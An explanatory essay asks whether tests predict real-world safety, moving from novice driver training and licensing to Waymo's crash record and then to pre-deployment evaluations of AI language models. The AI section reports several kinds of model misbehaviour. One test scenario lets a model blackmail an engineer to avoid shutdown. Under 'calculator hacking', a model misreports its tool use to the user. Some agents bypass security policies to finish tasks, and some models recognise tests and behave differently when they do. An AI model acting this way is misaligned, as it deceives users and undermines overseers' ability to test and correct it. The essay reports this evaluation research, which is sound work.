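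Finland, which made skid training compulsory in 1990, had less alarming results. Researchers sent questionnaires to 41,000 new drivers, half of whom had got their licences the year before the change, and about 75% replied. *Does increased confidence among novice drivers imply a decrease in safety?* reports that the training had no effect on slippery-road accidents among men or women. This large survey does not support the federation's paper, which lists Finland among the countries where skid training increased crashes. However, the comparison between the two years is imperfect, since one winter may have been icier than the other.

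The Finnish researchers also surveyed 1,300 drivers about their attitudes. Those who had taken the skid course were more confident in their skills and less afraid of slippery roads. If they drove on ice more often as a result, the extra exposure could have cancelled out any gain in skill. For example, if a course made each icy trip 10% safer but led people to make 25% more of them, crashes on ice would rise by about 12%:

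0.90 × 1.25 = 1.125

This can happen even if drivers judge the danger more accurately after the course. *Measuring car drivers' skills*, an economist's analysis of the Norwegian results, suggests that people overestimated the risk of slippery roads before the training, and that the course reduced the perceived risk by more than the real risk. If so, their exaggerated fear had been protecting them. The extra trips have some value to the people who make them, though other road users share the danger.

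Skills and confidence may also fade at different rates. Drivers rarely need to recover from a skid, so they can forget how to do it within a year or two but still remember that they took the course. In *Young drivers' overestimation of their own skill*, a Swedish experiment from 1996, Gregersen randomly assigned 53 learners to one of two half-hour lessons. One was designed to make them as good as possible at braking and swerving on a slippery surface, and the other to show them how limited and unpredictable their ability to do this was. A week later, learners from the first lesson rated their skill more highly than those from the second but performed no better.

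The experiment supports the idea that how people learn affects their confidence. But it had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the first lesson raised confidence or the second lowered it. With about 26 people per group, it could also have missed a moderate difference in skill.

SWOV's *What is the effect of skid courses?* says that courses that focus on preventing skids do not seem to have a negative effect, although people who take them seem less inclined to avoid slippery roads. Students may also learn a different lesson from the one intended. In *Conflicting goals of skid training* (1996), students from four Nordic countries rated manoeuvring skills as highly as anticipation after their courses.

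Most of this research predates electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding, so the exact figures may not apply to modern cars. But drivers can become overconfident about other skills too.

### What a short drive leaves out

Exams may also fail to predict crashes because they cover the wrong situations. The 2010 review by Helman and colleagues describes British research on the crashes that are more common among young drivers. These include crashes at night, on rural single-carriageway roads, or while turning across oncoming traffic, and crashes in which the driver goes too fast for the conditions or loses control without hitting another vehicle. An American road test, which usually takes place in daylight with an adult in the car, covers few of these situations.

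Even the right route would rarely produce a dangerous situation. The same review cites a study in which 911 American students had 3.2 collisions per 10,000 miles during their first 250 miles of licensed driving. At that rate, there would be about one collision in every 300 road tests of 10 miles each. Examiners therefore have to rely mostly on how candidates handle ordinary traffic to judge how they would handle danger.

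Hazard perception tests and Ohio's driving simulator show people many dangerous situations, but they predict crashes only weakly. This suggests that a lack of dangerous situations in driving tests is not the main problem. Including more of them may help a little, but the tests would still measure how well people perform at their best. A teenager in a simulator knows that someone is recording the results and has no friends in the car.

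### The DeKalb County trial

If skill prevents crashes, good training should reduce them. NHTSA tested this in DeKalb County, Georgia, in a trial that cost more than $4 million. Williams, Preusser and Ledingham (2009), in *Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum*, explain how researchers randomly assigned 16,338 high school students to three groups:

- 5,464 students took the Safe Performance Curriculum, with more than 70 hours of instruction in classrooms, in simulators, on a closed course and on the road, including some driving at night.
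- 5,430 took a much shorter course that taught little more than the skills they needed to pass the licensing test.
- 5,444 received no formal training.

In the first six months, students who had taken either course had fewer crashes per licensed driver than those who had taken neither, but the difference then disappeared. In a 2011 reanalysis, Peck put the initial reduction at 13.1%.

This does not prove that training works, even for a short time, for two reasons. First, random assignment made the three groups of students similar, but the students then decided when to get a licence. If a course encouraged cautious teenagers to get one sooner, the average trained driver would look safer even if the course had taught them nothing. Second, the two courses produced almost the same crash rate at six months. If driving skill explained the gain, the students with over 70 hours of instruction should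 have done better than those with minimal training.

Looking at all students, including those without a licence, avoids the selection problem. For each group:

crashes per student = share of students with a licence × crashes per licensed driver

If training lowers crashes per driver by 13.1%, a 15% increase in the number of teenage drivers cancels out the benefit. Peck (1996), in *Effectiveness of Novice Driver Education*, concluded that the DeKalb training had increased teenage accidents by leading students to get licences earlier. This is consistent with his later figure, because training can make each driver slightly safer while putting more teenagers on the road.

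*Driver education and teen crashes and traffic violations* reports that analyses following the trial's students for up to six years reached conflicting conclusions, and that researchers have questioned the control group and the statistical methods. The designers chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of about 15%, so the trial could have missed a smaller lasting benefit.

The argument about early licensing also depends on the licensing rules. Training gives less of a head start where everyone has to hold a learner's permit for the same length of time, but it still gives one where people who take a course can get a licence younger or skip some of the restrictions. Policymakers could keep the training and remove those benefits.

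A later Cochrane review of school driver education courses by Roberts (2001) found that they led to earlier licensing, but found no evidence that they reduced crashes. In one of the trials reviewed, 16% of trained students crashed, compared with 14.5% of the others. The relative risk was 1.10, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.59, so this trial alone provides very little evidence either way.

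In a rare encouraging result, a randomised Californian trial in 1979 found that students whose training included practice on an off-road course had about 30% fewer collisions than those who trained only on public roads. But the trial had no untrained group and did not account for how much people drove afterwards. Helman and colleagues, who describe the trial in their 2010 review, concluded that driver education as practised in the past had not reduced collisions.

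### The case for better training

Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia think the field gave up on driver training too soon. In *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, they argue that most early crashes result from errors caused by a lack of skill and experience, and cite estimates that driver error accounts for 76% to 94% of crashes. They also note that the gain in the DeKalb trial came in the first six months, when crash risk is highest, and that the trial predates modern training standards and graduated licensing.

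The error figures don't separate lack of skill from deliberate risk-taking. A driver who takes a bend too fast has made an error whether they misjudged the bend or wanted to impress a passenger, but only the misjudgment is a lack of skill. Even when skill is the problem, a course may not be able to teach in a few hours what people learn over months of driving.

The speed at which new drivers improve is better evidence for their view. The American students had 3.2 collisions per 10,000 miles in their first 250 miles, but about 0.7 by the time they had driven 1,000. In Nova Scotia, crash rates among new drivers aged 20 and over fell by 27% between their first month and their sixth. People do not mature enough in a few months to explain such drops. Their driving style may even get worse, since new British drivers reported more traffic violations over their first three years. Norway's Institute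 of Transport Economics also found that young drivers reported fewer errors but more deliberate violations as they gained experience.

So style seems a poor explanation for the early fall in crashes, though it could still explain much of the difference between drivers. New drivers are probably learning to recognise danger. In an experiment described in the 2010 review, people who had driven more than 1,000 miles since getting a licence had physical reactions to filmed hazards similar to those of experienced drivers, while people who had driven less did not.

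The Philadelphia researchers also rely on data from Ohio, where newly licensed 16- and 17-year-olds, who had to take professional lessons, crashed less than 18-year-olds, who did not have to. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Drivers Education on Traffic Safety*, found an even larger difference in crashes that caused death or serious injury. Drivers who had completed the required training had about 70% lower odds of such a crash in their first year.

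But fewer than 100 of the 133,273 drivers in that study had such a crash. Nearly all the trained drivers were also younger and had limits on night driving and passengers. These limits alone could explain why the difference was larger for severe crashes. In New South Wales, late-night trips with several passengers accounted for a far larger share of the deaths in first-year drivers' crashes than of the crashes.

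In the earlier Ohio study by Walshe and colleagues, 16-year-olds had 31% fewer crashes than 18-year-olds in their first two months, after adjusting for neighbourhood. If greater skill explained this, adjusting for exam failures and scores should have removed much of the gap. Adjusting for those and for time on a learner's permit reduced it only to 27%. This suggests that better exam performance was not the main reason the 16-year-olds crashed less, though greater skill could still be the reason, because the road test may miss the skills that matter.

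The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because "skill" can mean handling a car or noticing danger. The International Road Federation, which opposes teaching emergency manoeuvres, cites research in which hazard perception training made people take fewer risks, while training in physical driving skills made them take more. *Literature on driver training, motor sport, and crashes on public roads* also favours training in higher-level thinking skills, but calls the evidence limited and warns that many evaluations have serious flaws.

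### The Pennsylvania trial

The Philadelphia researchers are running the first American trial since DeKalb to randomly assign learners to professional driving lessons. They began enrolling 16- and 17-year-olds in Pennsylvania in August 2024 and want complete data from about 1,000, split equally among three groups. One group gets six hours of lessons with an instructor. Another gets about two hours of online training in noticing hazards and paying attention. The third spends about two hours learning online about vehicle maintenance, seat belts and car seats. The researchers expect to finish collecting data on the main outcomes in December 2027.

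They predict that the online hazard training will reduce crash risk more than the lessons will, but that the lessons will do more to help people pass the state exam. If they are right, the exam will reward learners for choosing the preparation that does less to reduce their crash risk.

The trial is too small to show whether training prevents crashes. At the crash rate of Ohio's 16-year-olds, each group of 333 would have only about nine police-reported crashes in the first two months. The researchers will also ask participants about crashes, but their main measure of risk is hard braking. Someone might brake hard because they noticed a hazard late or because they were following too closely, so this measure reflects both skill and driving style. The drivers also know that an app is monitoring them, so they may drive closer to their maximum performance than they typically would.

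Even so, the trial could help to separate the two views because it tests skill in a simulator before and after the training, and the app records speeding, phone use and distance driven. If training improves skill and reduces hard braking without changing how much or how fast people drive, the skill explanation will look stronger. If skill improves but people speed more or drive more, and their risk does not fall, that will support the sceptics. If the training doesn't improve skill, the trial will show that these courses don't work, but not whether greater skill would prevent crashes.

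A trial that counted crashes would have to be much larger. If 12% of new drivers crash in their first year, researchers need about 11,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-tenth reduction, to 10.8%. They should count crashes among everyone assigned to each group, including those who never get a licence, so that the result includes any effect of earlier licensing.

Ohio may provide evidence sooner by extending its training requirements to everyone under 21. Its limits on night driving and passengers have applied only to people under 18. If that doesn't change, researchers can study 18- to 20-year-olds who must train but don't face those limits. A fall in their crash rate per mile, relative to that of new drivers aged 21 to 24, would be much better evidence for training than the existing comparison between 16- and 18-year-olds. Researchers would still need to check who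 delays getting a licence to avoid the cost of training.

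## Can a driving test show that a driverless car is safe?

A road test can show that a driverless car isn't ready, but passing one is almost no evidence that the car is safe. Crashes are too rare for a short drive to show how often the car will have them. The best evidence comes from one company, Waymo, whose driverless cars have covered hundreds of millions of miles since their release. On city streets, they have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

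### Nevada's test of Google's car

Nevada officials gave Google's self-driving car a road test in Las Vegas on 1 May 2012. *How Google’s Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test* (Harris) describes the examiners' log. The car, a modified Toyota Prius, drove 22 km (about 14 miles) with a Google engineer in the driver's seat and two officials in the back. For each situation, the officials noted whether the car drove itself, needed some help or handed over control. It stopped for pedestrians, merged onto a freeway and backed off when a bicycle weaved in front of it. It braked to a halt at a road partly closed for construction, and the engineer had to take over. It also needed help with some turns.

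Google had chosen the route, which had no roundabouts, and had told the state that the car did not operate in snow, ice or dense fog. Bruce Breslow, who ran Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), wrote to colleagues that they could not fail the car for something Google said it couldn't do yet, a concession that a human learner would probably not get.

KQED's *Nevada Approves License For Google to Test Self-Driving Cars on Public Streets* reports that, after a further drive in Carson City, officials said the demonstrations showed the car was as safe as a human, or perhaps safer. Two short drives could not show that, but the licence only allowed Google to test its cars. A state committee also reviewed the company's safety plans, employee training and accident reporting, according to Insurance Journal's *Nevada Issues First Autonomous Vehicle Test License to Google* (2012).

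### Should a driverless car have to pass a licence test?

Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan proposed a licensing test for self-driving cars in 2015. One of their reasons was that manufacturers use different sensors, maps and software, so some cars would drive better than others, as some people do (Degroat, 2015, *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*). They thought the comparison with people was limited, because a teenager who practises in good weather may become better at driving in bad weather, while a car would need a software upgrade (Fortune, 2015).

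Henry Liu, also at the University of Michigan, made a similar proposal in 2024. According to Fortune (2024), he argued that any company confident enough to release its cars on a large scale should find a basic competency test easy, and he acknowledged that no test could prevent all crashes. An easy test could still keep a very poor system off the road. But if every serious company passed, regulators would learn little about how the companies differ, just as they learn little from American road tests about how teenage drivers differ.

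Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, thinks a road test leaves out half of what a licence requires. In *A Driver Test for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), he points out that no American state would license a 12-year-old, however well the child drove. The minimum age is a proxy for abilities the examiner never measures, such as noticing that something is wrong, becoming more cautious when unsure, and improvising. For example, a driver stuck behind a broken-down truck on a two-lane road has to decide whether to cross the double yellow line to get past. In *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020), Koopman adds that nobody knows how to check whether a car has the judgement of even a 16-year-old.

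*From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* makes much the same argument, but says that people get the benefit of the doubt "rightly or wrongly". Crash records suggest that new drivers often don't deserve it. Still, people who have some of the abilities driving requires tend to have the rest. Someone who can merge onto a freeway will almost certainly understand a police officer who waves them to a stop, whereas a driverless car may merge perfectly and fail to recognize the officer's signal.

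A road test suits driverless cars better than people in one way. Ordinary driving software should behave much the same whether or not an examiner is in the car, so the examiner would see something close to its typical performance, though only a very small sample of it.

### How many miles would be enough?

Suppose that a car has a probability p of failing in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a perfect record would still happen 5% of the time:

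(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If each mile counts as a trial, 14 miles without a crash gives an upper bound of 3/14, or about one crash every five miles. That is more than 600 times the collision rate of the American students in their first 250 miles of licensed driving, so a clean road test can't rule out that a car crashes far more often than a beginner.

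Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to deaths. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the number of miles a car would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher is:

n ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below the human rate, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. The human rate is 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars' rate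 is lower.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove, before release, that driverless cars cause no more deaths than human drivers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that releasing the cars before such proof exists might help them improve sooner and save more lives overall, although a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry.

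Strigini (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the calculation assumes neither the car nor the way people use it changes. In practice, companies update their software and expand to new cities. Miles driven before a small update are still informative, but people have to judge how informative, because the formula can't be used to work that out.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes over those miles with what human drivers would have had over the same distance:

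| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's own researchers did the analysis, using methods they had published in peer-reviewed journals. They counted the company's crashes from federally required reports, regardless of who was at fault. For the benchmark, they used police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary a lot within a city.

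They also raised the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. The airbag figures, which have no such adjustment, also show an 82% reduction.

Other differences are harder to remove. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day, and its cities get little snow. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo cites an insurance study that accounted for the old cars by comparing Waymo's cars with recent models, and found 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. These differences could explain the whole of the main result only if they made the human benchmark more than five times too high, which is hard to believe.

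The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Companies report far more minor incidents than people do, so the researchers judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

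The reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, so both could be right. The IIHS check is not fully independent, because it relies on crash reports and voluntary mileage data from Waymo. Other companies didn't publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates, and the good results are evidence only about Waymo.

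The evidence on deaths is weaker. The table implies that Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. That difference is convincing, but Waymo says it still has too few miles to test deaths separately. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only to a record without any deaths, and it is based on the national death rate rather than the rate on the streets where Waymo drives.

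Waymo has tried to fill this gap with simulations. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but they can't reveal new kinds of crash that only software would cause.

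### Construction zones and the freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that another tried to pass highway patrol cars the next day while they were deliberately holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, finding an "imminent hazard to public safety", as quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in the other states where it offered them.

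Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction closure, that no collision occurred, and that the episodes were largely isolated. The DMV called them recurring, which seems fairer because Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over construction zones, and its federal recall report in June described more than a dozen incursions. Waymo fixed the problem well enough to resume service, but evidently not completely. Google's car had also failed to handle construction in Nevada 14 years earlier, although it stopped.

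These incidents don't contradict Waymo's safety figures, which leave out freeways and count only crashes. But even an average that included freeways could hide a serious weakness. Suppose that construction zones account for 0.1% of human drivers' injury crashes, and that a driverless car is 20 times as likely as a human driver to have an injury crash there but 82% less likely elsewhere. It would still have about 80% fewer injury crashes overall, though workers in those zones would reasonably care more about the higher risk there.

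The 3/n rule assumes that failures are independent, but cars that run the same software can fail together, as when the three cars made the same mistake. A long record without failures may therefore be less reassuring than the rule suggests.

The DMV restricted the trips it considered most dangerous and let the cars keep driving elsewhere, much as graduated licensing does for new drivers. It is unclear whether this prevents injuries, because some passengers will travel with a human driver instead, and Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles to compare its freeway driving separately with people's.

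### What regulators require

Regulators now rely mainly on safety cases, staged permits and monitoring. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Under rules California adopted in April 2026, a company must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each of the two testing stages for ordinary cars. By the 3/n rule, 100,000 miles without an injury crash would give an upper bound of 30 injury crashes per million miles, about eight times the human benchmark in Waymo's analysis. The safety driver can also prevent crashes in the first 50,000 miles. The required testing can therefore reveal a very unsafe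 system, but it can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

The safety case has to provide most of the evidence that a driverless car is safe. It must cover at least 14 areas, and the DMV must be satisfied that the car poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Certain changes to a service require a modified permit and more evidence. Companies must also report their mileage, collisions, system failures and hard braking, and the DMV can limit where, how fast and in what weather their cars drive.

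In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for a statement of safety principles and a system for authorising self-driving vehicles. The government plans to implement it fully in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*. Regulations allowing permits of up to five years for driverless taxi and bus services came first, taking effect in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation*. The DVSA, which also runs the road test for human drivers, monitors these services and enforces the rules.

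The United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved its first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, test their cars in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring them after release, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They must also submit a safety case. A co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum that the rules rely more on these measures than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

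The UN rules require driverless cars to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's benchmark, and crash statistics can't easily show whether a car meets it. In its own testing, Waymo uses a model of a driver who is sober and watching the danger, but it says it can't calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

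A safety case answers much of Koopman's objection to a short test, since he wanted evidence of good engineering as well as good driving. But a persuasive safety case can still miss something. Waymo says it uses one before each release, but its cars have driven into construction zones. To find out whether safety cases predict crashes, researchers would need to compare the crash rates of companies whose cases regulators judged strong with those of companies whose cases they judged weak. California's new mileage reports could make that possible once enough companies have driven enough miles.

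## How well do pre-deployment evaluations of AI systems predict behaviour in use?

Nobody knows how well pre-deployment evaluations predict behaviour in general, because few studies compare an AI system's results before release with its behaviour afterwards. In the most thorough study, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, forecast how often its new models would misbehave. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates it later measured. Tests of ability have been worse at predicting how much AI helps people. Tests of behaviour can mislead because recent models can often recognise a test, and some behave differently when they do.

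### Knowledge, ability and behaviour

Most of these evaluations concern language models, the software behind chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser). Some test knowledge, as a theory exam does. For example, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether models could recall facts from the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic wrote to describe how its Claude models should behave. They warn that a model might memorise the document without internalising it, just as a driver can know the speed limit and ignore it.

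Other evaluations test what a model can do, or help people do. Anthropic gave people 16 hours to work with Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from November 2026, on a scenario involving either rare-earth elements or viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's system card, which developers publish with a new model to describe their tests. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

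A third kind of evaluation tests how a model tends to behave. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model plays an agent in a fictional company and can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Researchers run the scenario many times and count how often the model blackmails the engineer. A test of ability cannot replace this kind of test, because a model that could write a convincing blackmail message may never send one.

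### High scores and real help

A chatbot can do well on medical cases and still be little help to patients. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave ten medical scenarios to three chatbots and to 1,298 members of the public. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than a control group who could use any source. The gap was smaller for decisions about what to do next, such as calling an ambulance. The chatbots got 56.3% of these right, and the people using them less than 44.2%.

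People using the chatbots often left out important details and didn't always follow a correct suggestion. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures. The chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information, so the exact figures are probably out of date. But a test that supplies a complete description of the case still leaves out a difficult part of the job, which is getting that information from the patient.

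The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes another medical study, in which models with strong test scores gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. That shows only that a high score does not guarantee safety. More worryingly, the report also cites a finding that error-prone models had scored about as well before release as more reliable ones.

Programming has a similar gap. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers. According to the abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They could use AI only on randomly chosen tasks. Those tasks took 19% longer, although the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. Their mistake is a reason to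 be cautious about the claim by 27 of the 32 participants in the biology exercise that they couldn't have finished in time without the model.

The trial is weak evidence about today's much better tools. METR began a larger one in August 2025, but METR (2026) judged the data unreliable because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI. Those developers probably benefit a lot from AI, so leaving them out would make it look less useful than it is. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Both estimates are likely to be too low because of the missing developers.

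METR also compared automated scores with whether people would accept the work. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), it gave an AI agent 18 tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready for the projects to accept without changes. Common problems included poor documentation and too few tests. Someone could fix many of these quickly, so the work still had some value, but the score did not measure how much.

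*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 cases from education, healthcare and software, and finds that systems that scored well often failed to deliver reliable benefits. The cases cannot show how common such failures are, since people may be more likely to document a disappointing project than an uneventful one. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes one way a high score can mislead. An agent may complete a task by bypassing a security policy or failing to ask the user for confirmation, and a test that checks only the final result would count this as a success.

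Evaluators may also test something slightly different from what people use. They often send questions to a model through a programming interface, while the public uses an app that may also search the web. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that both the interface and access to search affected the model's answers, and recommends testing the finished product too. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five designers of safety tests for *Between Rigor and Reality* and found a gap between how useful the designers intended the tests to be and how useful they are in practice. Graders also struggle to agree on what counts as safe, which limits how well any score can predict behaviour.

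### OpenAI's forecasts

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like ordinary use by building them from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about its use of tools. The researchers used the share of replies showing each kind as their forecast for the released model. After release, they ran the same checks on real conversations.

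The researchers studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real results, though they had updated the method after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

OpenAI already had an evaluation made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The researchers compared it with the new method on kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The new method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, while the older one was right 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. The older evaluation covered only forbidden content. When the researchers included the other kinds of misbehaviour, the new method was right 84% of the time.

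The forecast rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones, on a logarithmic scale. This isn't comparable with the correlations between exams and drivers' crashes, which are all far lower, because luck strongly affects any one driver's record but mostly evens out over the huge numbers of conversations behind OpenAI's rates. Some kinds of misbehaviour are also much more common than others in every model, so even a crude forecast could have a high correlation.

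In fact, a very crude forecast did about as well for GPT-5.4. The researchers tried assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would be exactly as common as in the previous model:

| Change in the real rate | Kinds of misbehaviour | New method was closer | Assuming no change was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| By less than that | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| All | 20 | 11 | 9 |

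The first row is encouraging because developers most need to know about large changes. But nobody knows before release which rates will change. Also, if the two methods were equally good, there would still be about an 11% chance of the new one doing better in at least 8 of 11 comparisons.

Williams and colleagues measure the size of an error as a ratio:

error = max(forecast rate / real rate, real rate / forecast rate)

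The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute the error to differences between the simulation and the real system, and estimate that with a perfect simulation the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that better engineering could remove much of the error, though the researchers will need to show this on a future release.

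Calculator hacking is also evidence for the method. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated search of the simulated replies would have discovered it before release. As far as they know, it was the only important new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT during the period, so they had only one chance to test whether the method could find new kinds before release.

These results depend on the model that does the checking. If it misses a subtle deception in the simulation, it will probably miss it in real conversations too, and the forecast will look accurate. The conversations excluded business customers, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and anyone who attached a file. Rates often varied more while a model was in use than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the system, so a forecast can go out of date.

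Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, which is better than guessing but not accurate enough for an outside check to replace the company's own.

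Agents are harder to simulate because what they do depends on files and other software. OpenAI tested a simulation of its employees' coding sessions by asking a model to pick the real session from a pair. The model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, when the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, and records of how the tools usually respond. A realistic simulation should improve forecasts, but checking the accuracy of those forecasts requires comparing them with agents' later behaviour.

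For now, the best evidence that evaluations can predict behaviour consists of one company's forecasts for three of its own models.

### Behaviours too rare to appear in a test

A sample of ordinary conversations is unlikely to contain very rare failures. By the 3/n rule that applies to driverless cars, a failure that never appears in 100,000 conversations could still happen up to 3 times in every 100,000. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once in a simulation of a million is:

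1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 10%

Over a billion real conversations, it would happen about 100 times.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and other researchers at Anthropic, proposes a way to estimate such risks. A model can answer the same question differently each time. If a question produces a dangerous answer once in a million attempts, asking it once shows almost nothing. The researchers instead estimate each question's probability of producing a dangerous answer, then look at how the highest probability rises as they add more questions.

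They found that −ln(p) for the riskiest question, where p is the probability that it produces the behaviour, shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. If p is one in a million for the riskiest of 100 questions and one in 10,000 for the riskiest of 1,000, −ln(p) falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If it falls by another third, to about 6.1, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will produce the behaviour about once in 500 attempts.

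Researchers could predict behaviours in sets of questions up to 1,000 times larger than the ones they had tested. But the larger sets also consisted of test questions, so this does not show that the forecasts would hold for real users, who may ask things the researchers never thought of.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. Unlike ordinary driving software, a language model can reason about why someone has given it a task, and may then show its maximum rather than its typical performance.

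Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| The model identifies the transcript as a test when asked | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| Its written reasoning mentions that it is being evaluated | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (tests of behaviour only) |
| Its written reasoning considers how it is being overseen | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

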